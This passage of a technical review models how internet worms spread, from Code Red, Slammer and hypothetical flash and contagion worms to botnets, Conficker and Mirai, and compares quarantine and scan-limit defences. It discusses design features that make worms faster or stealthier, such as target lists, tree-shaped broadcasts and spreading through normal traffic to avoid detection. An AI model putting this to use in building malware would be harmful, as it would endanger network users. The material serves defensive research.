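The fraction N/2^32 is the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable host. With 360,000 such hosts, it is about one in 11,900. At six scans a second, or 21,600 an hour, an infected host finds about 1.8 vulnerable hosts an hour while almost all of them are still uninfected. A simulation by Staniford and colleagues supports the formula. For a worm with 10 scans a second and 300,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula gives a β of 2.5 per hour, and the simulated outbreak fitted a logistic curve with a β of 2.6.

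The match with Code Red's fitted value is less impressive than it looks, because the scan rate is uncertain. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that the worm ran 99 scanning threads in parallel and that each waited up to 21 seconds for an answer. If no address answered, this would give 4.7 scans a second and a β of 1.4. Some addresses do answer, which frees the thread sooner, so the real rate was probably higher. But Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes a second from each infected host, which would give a β of 3.3 and a doubling time of about 13 minutes, much faster than the actual outbreak. They may have been counting packets rather than scans. A computer that gets no answer to a connection request normally repeats it, so one scan can produce several packets.

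N is also uncertain, because 360,000 is roughly the number of hosts infected rather than the number vulnerable. The formula therefore gives β only to within a factor of about two, a range that includes the fitted values of 1.6 and 1.8.

### A doubling time of 23 or 37 minutes

With β = 1.8 per hour and no removal, the number of infected hosts doubles every ln 2/1.8 hours, or 23 minutes. With β = 1.6, it doubles every 26 minutes. Yet *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes.

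The difference very probably comes from calculating the doubling time as 1/β instead of ln 2/β. The preliminary report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimates that each host infected by Slammer infected 7 others per minute at first, and calls this equivalent to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, 1/β is 8.6 seconds and ln 2/β is 5.9 seconds, so they apparently used 1/β. Neither publication shows the calculation for Code Red, but the same conversion of its 1.6 per hour gives 37.5 minutes.

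An infected host takes 1/β on average to infect its next victim. Because these waits vary, the number of infected hosts grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, over a period of 1/β, whereas it would only double if every wait were exactly 1/β.

The Ohio counts also support the shorter doubling time. A doubling time of 23 minutes means a sixfold rise per hour, while one of 37 minutes means only a threefold rise. Scans above background rose 6.5-fold from the hour starting at 13:00 to the next, and 4.4-fold in the hour after that, when the outbreak was already beginning to slow.

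The infection rate determines the shape of the curve but not when it starts to climb. Rohloff and Basar stress that such a worm spreads randomly, although the equations are deterministic. If a worm with β = 1.8 per hour starts on a single host, chance in the first few infections shifts the whole curve earlier or later, with a standard deviation of about 43 minutes. If it starts on ten hosts, the standard deviation is about 11 minutes. Zou and colleagues ran a simulated outbreak 100 times from ten hosts and found almost no variation between runs. But early in their simulation, every infected host made its infection attempts at fixed intervals, which removes most of the randomness.

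### August and the number of hosts online

Code Red came back on 1 August, after machines with wrong clocks had kept it alive. In *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, Staniford (2001) found that the logistic curve fitted again, with a β of about 0.7 per hour. He had estimated β before growth began to slow, and used it to predict roughly when growth would stop. If the scan rate was unchanged, the formula for β implies that N had fallen to 0.7/1.8, or 39%, of its July value, which is about 140,000 hosts. Staniford and colleagues attributed the fall to patching.

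CAIDA's data seem to contradict this. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77% of the July total. They also tested a random sample of 10,000 July victims every day, and found that only 32% had the patch when the worm returned, though the share then rose to 64%. With 275,000 vulnerable hosts and six scans a second, β should have been about 1.4, twice the fitted value.

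A day's count of addresses differs from the number of infected hosts online at any one time. Between 2 and 16 August, the worm spread from two million addresses, but only 143,000 were active in the busiest ten minutes. Many internet providers gave customers a new address for each connection, so one infected machine could appear as many. Several machines sharing one address had the opposite effect. Moore and colleagues concluded that address counts do not accurately measure a worm's spread over more than 24 hours.

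Many of the hosts were also switched on for only part of the day. In each time zone, the number of active infected hosts rose sharply at around 8 in the morning, fell in the afternoon and evening, and was slightly lower at weekends. People do not usually switch off web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many victims were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Judging by their names, about 21% of the hosts active in early August were on home-type broadband or dial-up connections and only 0.5% were web servers, though more than half had no name.

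The N in the formula should be the number of vulnerable hosts online at once, and 143,000 is close to the 140,000 that the August growth rate implies. The match is partly luck, because the 143,000 comes from a later period, when a second worm, Code Red II, was infecting the same kind of machine and CAIDA's monitor could not distinguish the two. The July figure of 360,000 is also a count of addresses over most of a day. Still, the comparison shows how a forecaster could use an accurate count of infected addresses and get β wrong by a factor of two.

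### The two-factor model

The random constant spread model leaves out removal and keeps β fixed. Zou and colleagues thought both simplifications distorted its account of 19 July. During the day people cleaned, patched and disconnected machines, including some that the worm had not yet reached. The scans also disrupted the network by filling some routers' memory with entries for addresses they would never normally handle, which caused those routers to restart.

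Their two-factor model adds these effects. Let c be the fraction of hosts removed after infection and p the fraction that people patched or disconnected before infection, so that s + i + c + p = 1. Then

di/dt = β(t)si − δi,

dc/dt = δi,

dp/dt = μs(i + c), and

β(t) = β₀(1 − i)^η.

In the third equation, people protect their machines faster as more hosts have been infected, at a rate set by μ. In the fourth, the infection rate falls from its initial value β₀ as more infected hosts clog the network, and η determines how steeply. Without congestion and advance patching (η = 0 and μ = 0), the model reduces to the SIR model. If δ is also zero, it reduces to the SI model.

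For Code Red, Zou and colleagues chose β₀ = 0.8, δ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3 per unit of model time. A unit would have to be about 25 minutes for the early growth to match the outbreak. The number infected peaks at about 39% of all hosts, when the infection rate has fallen to 22% of its initial value. By then, about 60% of hosts have had the worm. The number infected then declines because removals outnumber new infections. This decline matches the fall in scans that two networks recorded in the last hours before midnight. The SI model cannot produce such a decline because its logistic curve stays near 100%.

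### Did the worm run out of hosts?

Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable server some hours before it stopped. Zou and colleagues replied that the simple model overestimates the spread late in the outbreak, and that the worm had infected only about 60% of vulnerable online hosts by 19:00 UTC.

Zou and colleagues were right that a level scan count does not prove saturation, because the count also levels off when new infections balance removals, even if many susceptible hosts remain. Moore and Shannon also expected that the worm would have infected more hosts if it had not stopped at midnight. But the 60% figure is an estimate from the model, since nobody knew how many vulnerable hosts had escaped infection. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the parameters to match the data, and with so many to adjust, a good fit is weak evidence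 for any one of them.

They also relied on CAIDA's data, which showed more than 150,000 of about 350,000 hosts stopping their scans before midnight. This probably overstates removal. Moore and colleagues report that most hosts stopped in the last hour before midnight, and some of those may have had fast clocks. After the main monitor failed at 16:30, a host could also scan until midnight and have its last recorded scan well before then, because at six scans a second it would hit the two Berkeley networks only about once in 90 minutes. The backup data from the large network would have caught some of these hosts, but those data were only a sample of the traffic.

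The number of scans is a better test of the two models than the shape of the curve. In both models, a susceptible host catches the worm at a rate of β(t)i. If every attempt on a vulnerable host succeeds, the worm tries that host's address at the same rate. Because the worm picks addresses at random, it tries all addresses equally often, including unused ones. The network in Ohio had 65,536 addresses, according to Zou and colleagues. If nearly all vulnerable hosts had the worm and β was still 1.8 per hour, the network should have received about 118,000 attempts an hour. At six scans a second per host, these attempts would come from about 101,000 different hosts, since some hosts would try more than once. The two-factor model starts with the same rate, but at its peak β has fallen to 0.4 and only 39% of hosts are infected, so the network should have received about 10,000 attempts an hour.

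In the hour starting at 19:00 UTC, the Ohio network recorded scans from 115,100 different sources, of which about 2,600 were background. The simple model's estimate is about 10% too low, and the two-factor model's is too low by a factor of ten. Congestion near the victims could have blocked infections without reducing the scans that reached Ohio, but infected hosts as a whole cannot have slowed their scanning nearly as much as the two-factor model requires.

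The simple model goes wrong at the end, where it keeps the scan count level until midnight. The number of sources in Ohio dropped by a fifth in the hour starting at 20:00, although the number of scans did not. For 19:00, however, "almost all" was probably more accurate than 60%.

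## 2002 to 2004: Slammer, flash worms and the limits of speed

Even at the start, only about one in 12,000 of Code Red's scans could find a vulnerable host, and later most of the hosts it found were already infected. By August 2001 Nicholas Weaver had described a worm that could infect every vulnerable server on the internet within 15 minutes. He called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark that in the future everyone would be famous for 15 minutes. In *Flash Worms*, Staniford (2001) then described a variant that would need less than 30 seconds.

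Some people doubted this. Zalewski (2001), in *Re: Flash Worms*, replied the next day that the internet's machines differ and its links fail. Staniford (2001), in *Flash Worms and congestion*, quotes another critic, Jose Nazario, who complained of "blind acceptance" of both ideas, and Robert Graham, who remarked that nobody would really believe in a 30-second worm until somebody released one.

### Fewer wasted scans

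Staniford and colleagues worked out both ideas in their 2002 paper. A worm can save time through each of the three factors in the logistic equation, di/dt = βi(1 − i). Scanning faster or exploiting a flaw in more widely used software raises β. Starting with a list of likely victims raises the initial value of i, because the worm then has thousands of hosts within seconds. If the copies coordinate their scans so that they rarely try the same address twice, the factor 1 − i slows the spread less.

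The list helps because a worm that starts on one host takes a long time to infect the first few percent of vulnerable hosts. In a population of 300,000 vulnerable hosts, reaching the first 10,000 takes 73% of the time needed to reach half the population. Random scanning also slows the end of the spread. Going from 50% to 99.99% infected takes as long as going from 0.01% to 50%, because copies keep trying addresses that others have already tried. If no copy ever tried an address that had already been tried, the factor 1 − i would disappear and growth would stay exponential until the worm ran out of hosts.

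The table applies the equation to the 300,000 hosts in the paper's simulations and assumes that all 10,000 machines on the list are vulnerable.

| Worm | β per hour | Time to 50% | Time to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scans a second, starting on one host | 2.5 | 5.0 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 100 scans a second, starting on one host | 25 | 30 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 100 scans a second, starting on 10,000 hosts | 25 | 8 minutes | 30 minutes |
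| The same, with no repeated scans | 25 | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

In the simulations, the worm with 100 scans a second took just under an hour, and adding the list and the coordination cut this to roughly 15 minutes. That time falls between the last two rows, as expected, because the simulated copies coordinated imperfectly. Each copy also stopped scanning once it had met two infected hosts without finding a new one, so only a few were still scanning by the end.

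### Contagion

The same paper describes a contagion worm, which spreads more slowly to avoid detection. It waits for its host to exchange data with another machine in the ordinary way, and infects that machine during the exchange. Its infection rate therefore cannot exceed the rate at which hosts normally make new contacts. Because the worm never scans, monitoring unused addresses, as researchers did for Code Red, would not detect it.

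To estimate how far a contagion worm could spread, Staniford and colleagues examined traffic from KaZaA, a popular file-sharing program, entering and leaving a large university in November 2001. That month, the university's 5,800 KaZaA hosts exchanged data with about 9 million outside addresses. If all 5,800 had carried the worm from the start, and one flaw had worked on every machine, the worm would have reached those 9 million addresses within the month. The number of machines is uncertain because an address is not always one computer, as the Code Red counts had shown.

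The estimate leaves out infections that the 9 million machines would have passed to one another, so the real spread would probably have been much faster. Each of the university's hosts averaged at least 50 new outside contacts a day. If hosts elsewhere had made only a tenth as many, and every contact had passed the worm on, the number infected would at first have doubled about every three hours. That is fast, though slower than a Warhol worm. But nobody knew how typical the university was, or how many people used KaZaA.

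A contagion worm spreads through existing contacts rather than by random mixing, so hubs matter again. Among outside machines that contacted at least three university hosts, the share with k or more such contacts fell off roughly as k^(−2.1), which means the share with exactly k fell off roughly as k^(−3.1). In the model by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, hubs push the epidemic threshold towards zero if that share falls off as k^(−3) or more slowly, so the measured contacts are just outside this range. Staniford and colleagues thought the model useful in general, but criticised the two physicists for confusing the internet's wiring with the networks through which people use email and the web.

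### Ten minutes in January 2003

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It infected computers running Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program, through a flaw for which a patch had been available since the previous summer. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and considered this a lower bound. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. It did no deliberate damage, but its traffic cut off many networks, and airlines had to cancel flights.

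For the first minute the infected population grew exponentially, with a published doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The formula for β from scan rates gives a check on this. Infected hosts made about 4,000 scans a second on average early on, so with 75,000 vulnerable hosts

β = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 = 0.07 per second,

and the doubling time is ln 2/0.07, or about 10 seconds.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 8.5 seconds, like Code Red's 37 minutes, are very probably 1/β and not a doubling time. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) calls the 8.5 seconds a time constant, the usual name for 1/β. Moore and colleagues estimated 7 infections a minute, which makes β 0.12 per second, so the formula gives only 60% of the measured infection rate. Either about 125,000 vulnerable hosts or a scan rate of 6,700 a second would explain the difference. Moore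 and colleagues had no doubt that more than 75,000 hosts were infected, so the first explanation is plausible, but the data can't decide between the two.

A flaw in Slammer's random number generator made it hard to collect better data. Each copy scanned only part of the address space, so many infected hosts never contacted a monitored address. The researchers could estimate the worm's total scan rate, because the copies together covered all addresses about equally, but they could not tell how many hosts were infected in the first few minutes. Their best record, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, ended after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, shortly before the scan rate peaked.

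Slammer scanned hundreds of times as fast as Code Red because it fitted into one packet and needed no reply. Code Red's threads spent most of their time waiting for replies, so network delay limited how fast it scanned. A host infected with Slammer sent the whole worm to one address after another without waiting, so it could scan as fast as its internet link allowed. A link of 100 megabits per second can carry about 31,000 of Slammer's 404-byte packets a second, and the highest rate that Moore and colleagues observed was 26,000.

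Fast scanning also makes less common software vulnerable to worms. If a worm exploited a flaw found on only 20,000 hosts and scanned at Code Red's rate of six scans a second, the number of infected hosts would double every seven hours, giving administrators a few days to react. At 4,000 scans a second, it would double every 37 seconds.

Slammer caused most of its infections within ten minutes, before administrators could respond, so the removal rate during that period was practically zero. Many networks began to filter out the worm's packets within an hour, which reduced congestion but came too late to prevent infections.

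### When the links filled

Under the logistic model, at 7 new infections per host per minute, Slammer would have spread from one host to 90% of 75,000 in about two minutes. The model fitted the early data extremely well, but the measured scan rate then levelled off abruptly. If 75,000 hosts had each kept up 4,000 scans a second, the total rate would have reached 300 million scans a second. Instead, it peaked after about three minutes at 55 million, or about 730 per host.

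Vern Paxson (2004), in *looking for Slammer infectee access link speeds*, explained the main reason to a mailing list of network operators. One infected machine could often fill the link between its site and the rest of the internet. Further infections at the same site had to share that link, so they added nothing to the worm's total scan rate. This sharing breaks the assumption that infections are independent, which the first version of Code Red broke because its copies shared lists of addresses. Some networks also failed altogether under the load.

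Kesidis (2005), in *PSU worm modeling and emulation project*, presents a model of this effect, developed in work with Weaver, Paxson and others. Suppose there are M sites with C vulnerable hosts each, and a site sends σ scans a second once at least one of its hosts has the worm, however many others follow. Let h be the infected fraction of all hosts. A site is clean only if all C of its hosts are clean, so the share of infected sites is 1 − (1 − h)^C. Kesidis uses a separate equation for each possible number of infected hosts at a site, but for a worm that starts small they reduce to

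dh/dt = (σM / 2^32) × [1 − (1 − h)^C] × (1 − h).

With one host per site (C = 1), this is the logistic equation again. With more hosts per site, growth is exponential at first, at the rate σCM/2^32, because the first infections nearly all happen at different sites. Once almost every site has the worm, the expression in square brackets stays close to 1. Each remaining clean host then faces a constant risk of infection, however many hosts are already infected.

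Kesidis fitted the model to Slammer using about 4,100 sites, 18 vulnerable hosts per site and 15,000 scans a second from each infected site. The table shows what these values imply.

| Hosts infected | Sites infected | Total scans per second | Scans per second per infected host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 10 million | 14,000 |
| 4% | 52% | 32 million | 11,000 |
| 12% | 90% | 55 million | 6,200 |
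| 50% | nearly 100% | 61 million | 1,700 |
| 100% | 100% | 61 million | 830 |

The total scan rate is close to its maximum when only about one host in eight has the worm. Inferring from a level scan rate that the worm had run out of hosts was roughly right for Code Red but would have been badly wrong for Slammer. In the model, infection takes another two and a half minutes to rise from 12% of hosts to 90%, which is compatible with a scan rate that peaks after three minutes and 90% infection within ten.

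*A model of the spread of randomly scanning Internet worms* (2008) reports that this model accurately represents Slammer's total scan rate. The model is less accurate for early growth. Its parameters imply an initial infection rate of 0.26 per second, more than twice Moore and colleagues' estimate, because it uses a rate of 15,000 scans a second, nearly four times their early average. Real sites also differ in size and link speed. Kesidis reports that a version with several classes of site, based on where Slammer's victims were, matched both the total scan rate and the rate per infected host.

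### Half a second for a million hosts

A flash worm doesn't search at all. Somebody has listed the vulnerable hosts beforehand, and each copy receives a part of the list to infect. The infections form a tree. If every copy infects k others, the number of generations needed to reach N hosts is roughly

log N / log k.

Reaching a million hosts takes 20 generations with k = 2, six with k = 10, and two with k = 1,000. The total time is the number of generations multiplied by the time per generation. A generation takes longer as k rises because each copy has to send more packets.

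In 2002 Staniford and colleagues estimated that a flash worm could infect three million vulnerable web servers in less than 30 seconds. They assumed that each copy would send itself to ten servers (k = 10), which gives seven generations, and allowed about three seconds for a copy to do this over a slow home connection. In 2004, with data from Slammer, they wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time.

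The 2004 paper by Staniford and colleagues imagines a version of Slammer with a million targets. A packet took 103 milliseconds on average to cross the internet, during which a fast host could send 277 more. Sending was thus cheap compared with waiting, and a broad tree with few generations was quickest. In the one they settled on, the first host infects 9,260 others and each of these infects 107 more, for a total of 1,000,080. Their formula has three parts:

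- The first host needs 0.08 seconds to send its 9,260 packets.
- Each host in the next generation needs 0.04 seconds to send 107 packets.
- The two journeys across the network take 0.21 seconds.

The sum is 0.33 seconds, almost two thirds of which is travel time. These figures are averages, though, and some parts of the internet take much longer to reach than others. In a simulation with the measured spread of delays and link speeds, the worm infected 95% of the hosts in 0.51 seconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. A worm that has to open a connection first, as Code Red did, took 1.3 and 3.3 seconds.

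Network travel time limits how fast a worm can spread, but the simulated worm had not quite reached that limit. In *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, Nicol (2006) kept the same assumptions about bandwidth and delay and found that sending the copies in a better order made the worm nearly twice as fast for a million hosts. All these results assume that the first host has a 750-megabit-per-second link and that the second-generation hosts come from the fastest 5%. They also assume an accurate target list, which is the hardest condition to judge from a simulation.

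### A broadcast instead of an epidemic

The compartmental models do not describe such a worm, because they assume random mixing, whereas the worm's tree sets in advance which host infects which. The first copy infects 9,260 hosts, each of those infects 107 more, and the remaining 990,820 infect none. No copy is typical, so neither R0 nor an epidemic threshold has a useful meaning. Adding infected hosts outside the plan would not speed up the spread.

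Failed infections also reduce the reach of a tree-based worm more than that of a randomly scanning one. If 10% of the vulnerable hosts turn out to be patched, a randomly scanning worm's infection rate falls by 10% and its doubling time rises by 11%, but it still reaches the other 90% eventually. In a tree, a host gets the worm only if every host on the path above it was vulnerable. If a share f of the list is wrong, the chance of infection at level j is (1 − f)^j. With f = 10%, the two-level tree still reaches 81% of the list, but a tree with k = 2 and 19 levels below the first host reaches only 15%. With f = 20%, the deep tree reaches 2%. Sending the worm to each host by more than one route reduces these losses but takes longer.

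Ha and Ngo, in *On the trade-off between speed and resiliency of Flash worms*, treat the spread of a flash worm as the problem of broadcasting a message over a network. They look for the best tree and the best order of sending, and prove that finding the fastest plan is NP-hard if delays differ between pairs of hosts, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case. This is a scheduling problem, and its answer depends on differences between individual links that a compartmental model averages out.

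Against Code Red, defenders had several hours in which they could in principle have lowered β or raised δ. An alarm about a flash worm has to cross the same internet as the worm, and takes about as long. The 2004 paper therefore suggests that defenders might have to delay suspicious traffic until they can tell whether it is a worm. It suggests that the best hope for now is to keep lists of vulnerable addresses away from attackers.

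### The warning and the record

Slammer appeared about five months after the 2002 paper and confirmed its main warning, that a worm could infect most of its hosts before anybody could respond. It used the simplest method the paper had described, random scanning without coordination, and its spread can be explained without a list of first victims. Only its β was extraordinary, because each infected host averaged about 4,000 scans a second, while the paper had expected even poor connections to allow more than 100.

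Zalewski's objection was partly right. Links filled up and networks failed, which made the outbreak several times slower than the logistic curve predicted. It still took ten minutes, less than the 15 that Zalewski had not believed possible, though Slammer had far fewer hosts to infect than Weaver had assumed.

Staniford and colleagues knew of no flash worm in 2004, and Ha and Ngo still called such worms hypothetical in a later paper. The physical argument for their speed is sound, since it rests on measured delays and simple addition. But the simulations cannot be used to estimate how likely someone is to obtain a good list of vulnerable machines and decide to use it. Slammer is little help in estimating this, because Moore and colleagues could not find out who had released it, where or why.

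## 2003 to 2025: removal, botnets and the forecasting record

People had no time to remove Slammer before it spread. They had hours to remove Code Red, but needed weeks. Moore, Shannon and colleagues reported in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that most of Code Red's hosts still had the security flaw until 16 days after the outbreak. An infection that lasts 16 days and causes 1.8 new ones an hour has an R0 of about 700. To bring the worm below the epidemic threshold, people would have had to clean machines within an average of 33 minutes of infection.

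Moore and colleagues therefore studied ways to block a worm's traffic automatically. In the equations, a host counts as removed when the network blocks its traffic, even though the worm is still running on it.

### How fast a quarantine has to be

Their simulation had 360,000 vulnerable hosts among 2^32 addresses, and each infected host tried 10 random addresses a second. At first they assumed that the whole internet would take part in the defence. They compared two methods:

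- Address blacklisting drops everything that comes from an infected host's address. The system has to detect each infected host separately, and a fixed reaction time passes before the block takes effect.
- Content filtering drops any packet that contains the worm's code, whoever sends it. The system has to react only once, after the first infection.

In simulations by Moore and colleagues with no defence, the worm infected an average of 55% of hosts within four hours, but in 95% of runs the figure could be as high as 80%. The researchers thought it unwise to plan for the average, so they ran each setting at least 100 times and used the 95th percentile. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept the worm to 1% of hosts after 24 hours. Blacklisting met this standard if the reaction time was below 20 minutes, and filtering did so if it was below two hours.

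The 20-minute figure comes from the infection rate, β. With 10 scans a second, β is 10 × 360,000 / 2^32 per second, or about 3 per hour, so an infected host takes 20 minutes on average to find a victim. If the network cuts it off after a time R, it infects βR others. This is the reproduction number, and it reaches 1 when R is 20 minutes. Moore and colleagues add that with any slower reaction the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable host, but their own assumptions imply a smaller outbreak. A reaction time of 30 minutes gives a reproduction number of 1.5, and by the SIR equations the worm stops spreading after infecting about 59% of vulnerable hosts.

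Filtering can be slower because one reaction stops all copies at once. The worm grows unhindered until then, but after two hours at β = 3, one infected host has become about 400, which is still only about 0.1% of the total.

Defenders have less time to contain faster worms. To keep a worm that scans 100 times a second to 10% of hosts, blacklisting has to work within about 3 minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 scans a second, filtering has to work within 2 minutes. Slammer's infection rate, β, was nearly the same as that of the worm scanning 1,000 times a second, because Slammer scanned about four times as fast but had about a fifth as many hosts to find.

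### Gaps in the fence

In the second half of the study, Moore and colleagues used a routing table from 19 July 2001 to map the internet as 11,582 separately run networks, and placed 338,652 of Code Red's real victims on the map. They then let only some of the networks filter, with a reaction time of two hours and a worm making 10 scans a second. The results depended heavily on which networks took part. If 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of all hosts in a day. If the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them, it infected less than 5%. The ten largest providers alone were on 88% of the paths between vulnerable hosts.

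Even filtering by the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm making 100 scans a second, however quickly the providers reacted. Their filters covered 98.9% of the paths between hosts. If the remaining 1.1% had been spread evenly, the worm would have grown like an unfiltered one making about one scan a second, doubling every 2.2 hours. Starting from ten hosts, it would have infected only about 5% after a day. The simulated worm probably spread further because the open paths were clustered, for instance inside large networks, so a copy that reached a cluster found many victims nearby. As in the networks with hubs, an average β underestimates the spread when contacts are uneven.

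Another proposal at the time was to limit how many new addresses a machine could contact per second. Moore and colleagues estimated that this could slow a worm up to tenfold if everyone adopted it, but that growth would remain exponential.

### A limit on the total number of scans

Unlike a limit on the scan rate, a limit on the total number of scans per host can make R0 less than 1. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi showed this in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (2005) with a branching process, a random model in which each infected host infects a random number of others.

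Let p = N/2^32 be the chance that a random address belongs to one of the N vulnerable hosts, and suppose that the defence stops every infected host after M scans. Let q be the chance that the line of infections starting from one host dies out. Each scan either finds nothing, with probability 1 − p, or finds a host whose own line also has to die out, with probability pq. The line dies out only if all M scans end in one of these two ways, so

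q = (1 − p + pq)^M.

One solution is always q = 1. Plotted against q, the right-hand side is a curve that bends upwards and reaches 1 at q = 1, where its slope is Mp. If Mp is no greater than 1, the curve stays above the line of equal values everywhere to the left of that point, so q = 1 is the only solution and extinction is certain. If Mp is greater than 1, the curve crosses the line at a smaller value of q, and the worm has a chance of surviving. The condition for certain extinction is therefore

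M ≤ 1/p = 2^32 / N.

The product Mp is the average number of hosts that an infected host infects, so this is the threshold R0 = 1 again. For Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts, the limit is about 11,930 scans. For Slammer, Sellke and colleagues assume 120,000 vulnerable hosts and get a limit of 35,791 scans.

The condition does not depend on time, so a worm gains nothing by scanning slowly to avoid detection. An infected host uses up 11,930 scans in 33 minutes at six scans a second, or in eight days at one scan a minute, but in both cases it infects one other host on average.

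A worm that is certain to die out can still infect many hosts first if M is close to the limit. An outbreak that starts on I₀ hosts infects an average of I₀/(1 − Mp) hosts in total. The table gives this average for a worm like Code Red that starts on ten hosts, along with the 95th percentile that Sellke and colleagues calculated.

| Scans allowed per host | Reproduction number | Average total infected | 95% of outbreaks stay within |
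|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | 27 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | 150 |

With a limit of 11,900, which is still below the threshold, the average would be about 3,900. In 1,000 simulated outbreaks with a limit of 10,000, the totals closely matched the theory.

To test whether such a limit would disrupt ordinary work, Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of connections from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. About 97% of the machines had contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest had contacted about 4,000, so a limit of 5,000 a month would not have stopped any of them. But the records are from a research laboratory with no known worm traffic at the time, and a busy mail server or a file-sharing program could easily exceed the limit.

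The proof also needs several conditions that are hard to meet outside a simulation. Somebody must clean each machine that reaches the limit before it may scan again. The limit must also apply to nearly every vulnerable host. Suppose the limit is 5,000, but one vulnerable host in 20 ignores it and scans six times a second for a day. Each of these hosts infects about 43 others, which raises the average number of infections per infected host from 0.42 to about 2.6, and the worm spreads.

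Finally, p has to be small and known. In a company network where one in ten addresses belongs to a vulnerable machine, a worm that scans locally reaches the threshold after ten scans. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* describes hardware that can stop a scanning host after fewer than ten, with few false alarms. No limit is useful against a flash worm, which has a list of vulnerable hosts, because nearly every contact is a new infection.

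### Machines that are off at night

From about 2003, attackers increasingly kept remote control of the machines they infected, forming networks called botnets. A botnet may last for months or years, so computer users' daily habits, which hardly mattered for Slammer, affect it throughout.

Dagon, Zou and Lee collected data for *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones* (2006) by having the domain names of botnets' control servers redirected to their own computer, called a sinkhole. Infected machines then connected to it instead of to the attacker. In six months they observed about 50 botnets, one with more than 350,000 members. The number of active machines rose and fell every day, as it had with Code Red.

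Their model multiplies the number of hosts by α(t), the fraction that is switched on at time t. With c for the fraction of hosts already removed, the equation for one time zone becomes

di/dt = βα(t)²i(1 − i − c) − δα(t)i.

α is squared in the first term because the infected host and its victim must both be on. It appears only once in the second term because people normally notice and clean a machine only while using it. With several time zones, each zone has its own α and its own equation, which adds up the infections arriving from all zones.

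Because of the square, a worm's spread depends on when machines are on as well as for how long. Suppose all machines in each time zone are on for 12 hours of the day and half are on for the other 12. Two hosts in the same time zone are then both on for an average of 62.5% of the day. If they are on opposite sides of the world, so that one's day is the other's night, the average is 50%. A worm therefore spreads more easily among machines with the same hours.

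The daily rhythm can also make early growth a misleading way to rank outbreaks. In a calculation for a worm like Code Red, a worm released at midnight UTC spread faster at first than one released at 06:00. About eight hours after release, the 06:00 worm was ahead because its hosts were coming online while the midnight worm's were going offline. A release at noon UTC produced the most infections within six hours.

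Dagon and colleagues compared the model with data on the largest botnet's European members and found that it followed the daily waves much better than the SIR model, which doesn't produce such waves. The test provides little evidence about the model's accuracy during the growth phase, because the sinkhole began recording only after somebody had discovered the botnet.

Dagon and colleagues also fitted the model to one botnet and applied it to others, which few worm modellers did. Three botnets had used the same security flaw within three weeks. The curve from the first matched the daily pattern of the other two well in Europe, and less well in North America and Asia. But they had first scaled all three curves to the same height, and they acknowledge that the model predicts a botnet's dynamics but not the number of machines infected. They also did not know how long a fitted α(t) remains valid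 as people replace their computers and change their habits.

### Conficker's long decline

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. A third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then security companies and researchers had begun to take over the domain names the attackers used to control the botnet, and the attackers eventually abandoned it. Later changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflected removal, which makes Conficker unusually good evidence on the removal rate, δ.

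*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines still had the worm six years later. A forum post, *vintage botnets* (pewpewpew, 2015), quotes a passage from the study that gives a median decay rate across countries of 0.009, equivalent to a fall of 37% in a year. The rate must therefore be per week, so the number of infected machines halved about every 18 months. This is a net rate, so if the worm was still infecting new machines, as it could without its owners' help, people were removing it somewhat faster.

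Several countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on Conficker. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. People seemed to replace computers running Windows XP faster than they cleaned infected ones. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers may not have acted because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous, so δ may partly depend on how much harm an infection appears to do.

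### Mirai

Mirai, which began to spread on 1 August 2016, infected cameras, video recorders, home routers and other small devices that still had their factory passwords. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives a doubling time of 76 minutes for the first hours. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), counted nearly 65,000 infected devices after 20 hours. At that doubling time, one infected device would become about 57,000 in 20 hours, which agrees well with their count.

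eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that the number then settled at 200,000 to 300,000, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. After the peak it halved about every five weeks, a far faster decline than Conficker's.

Like Code Red, Mirai disappeared when a device restarted, but the device could be infected again if its password was unchanged. This is close to the SIS model, which would explain the level period. The later peak does not fit the model, which assumes a fixed number of hosts, N. Mirai's author published the source code at the end of September, and other people produced versions that could infect more kinds of device, which raised N during the outbreak. These versions also competed for the same devices. Each removed its rivals when it took over a device, so the removal of one version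 was also a new infection by another.

### Ever infected and infected now

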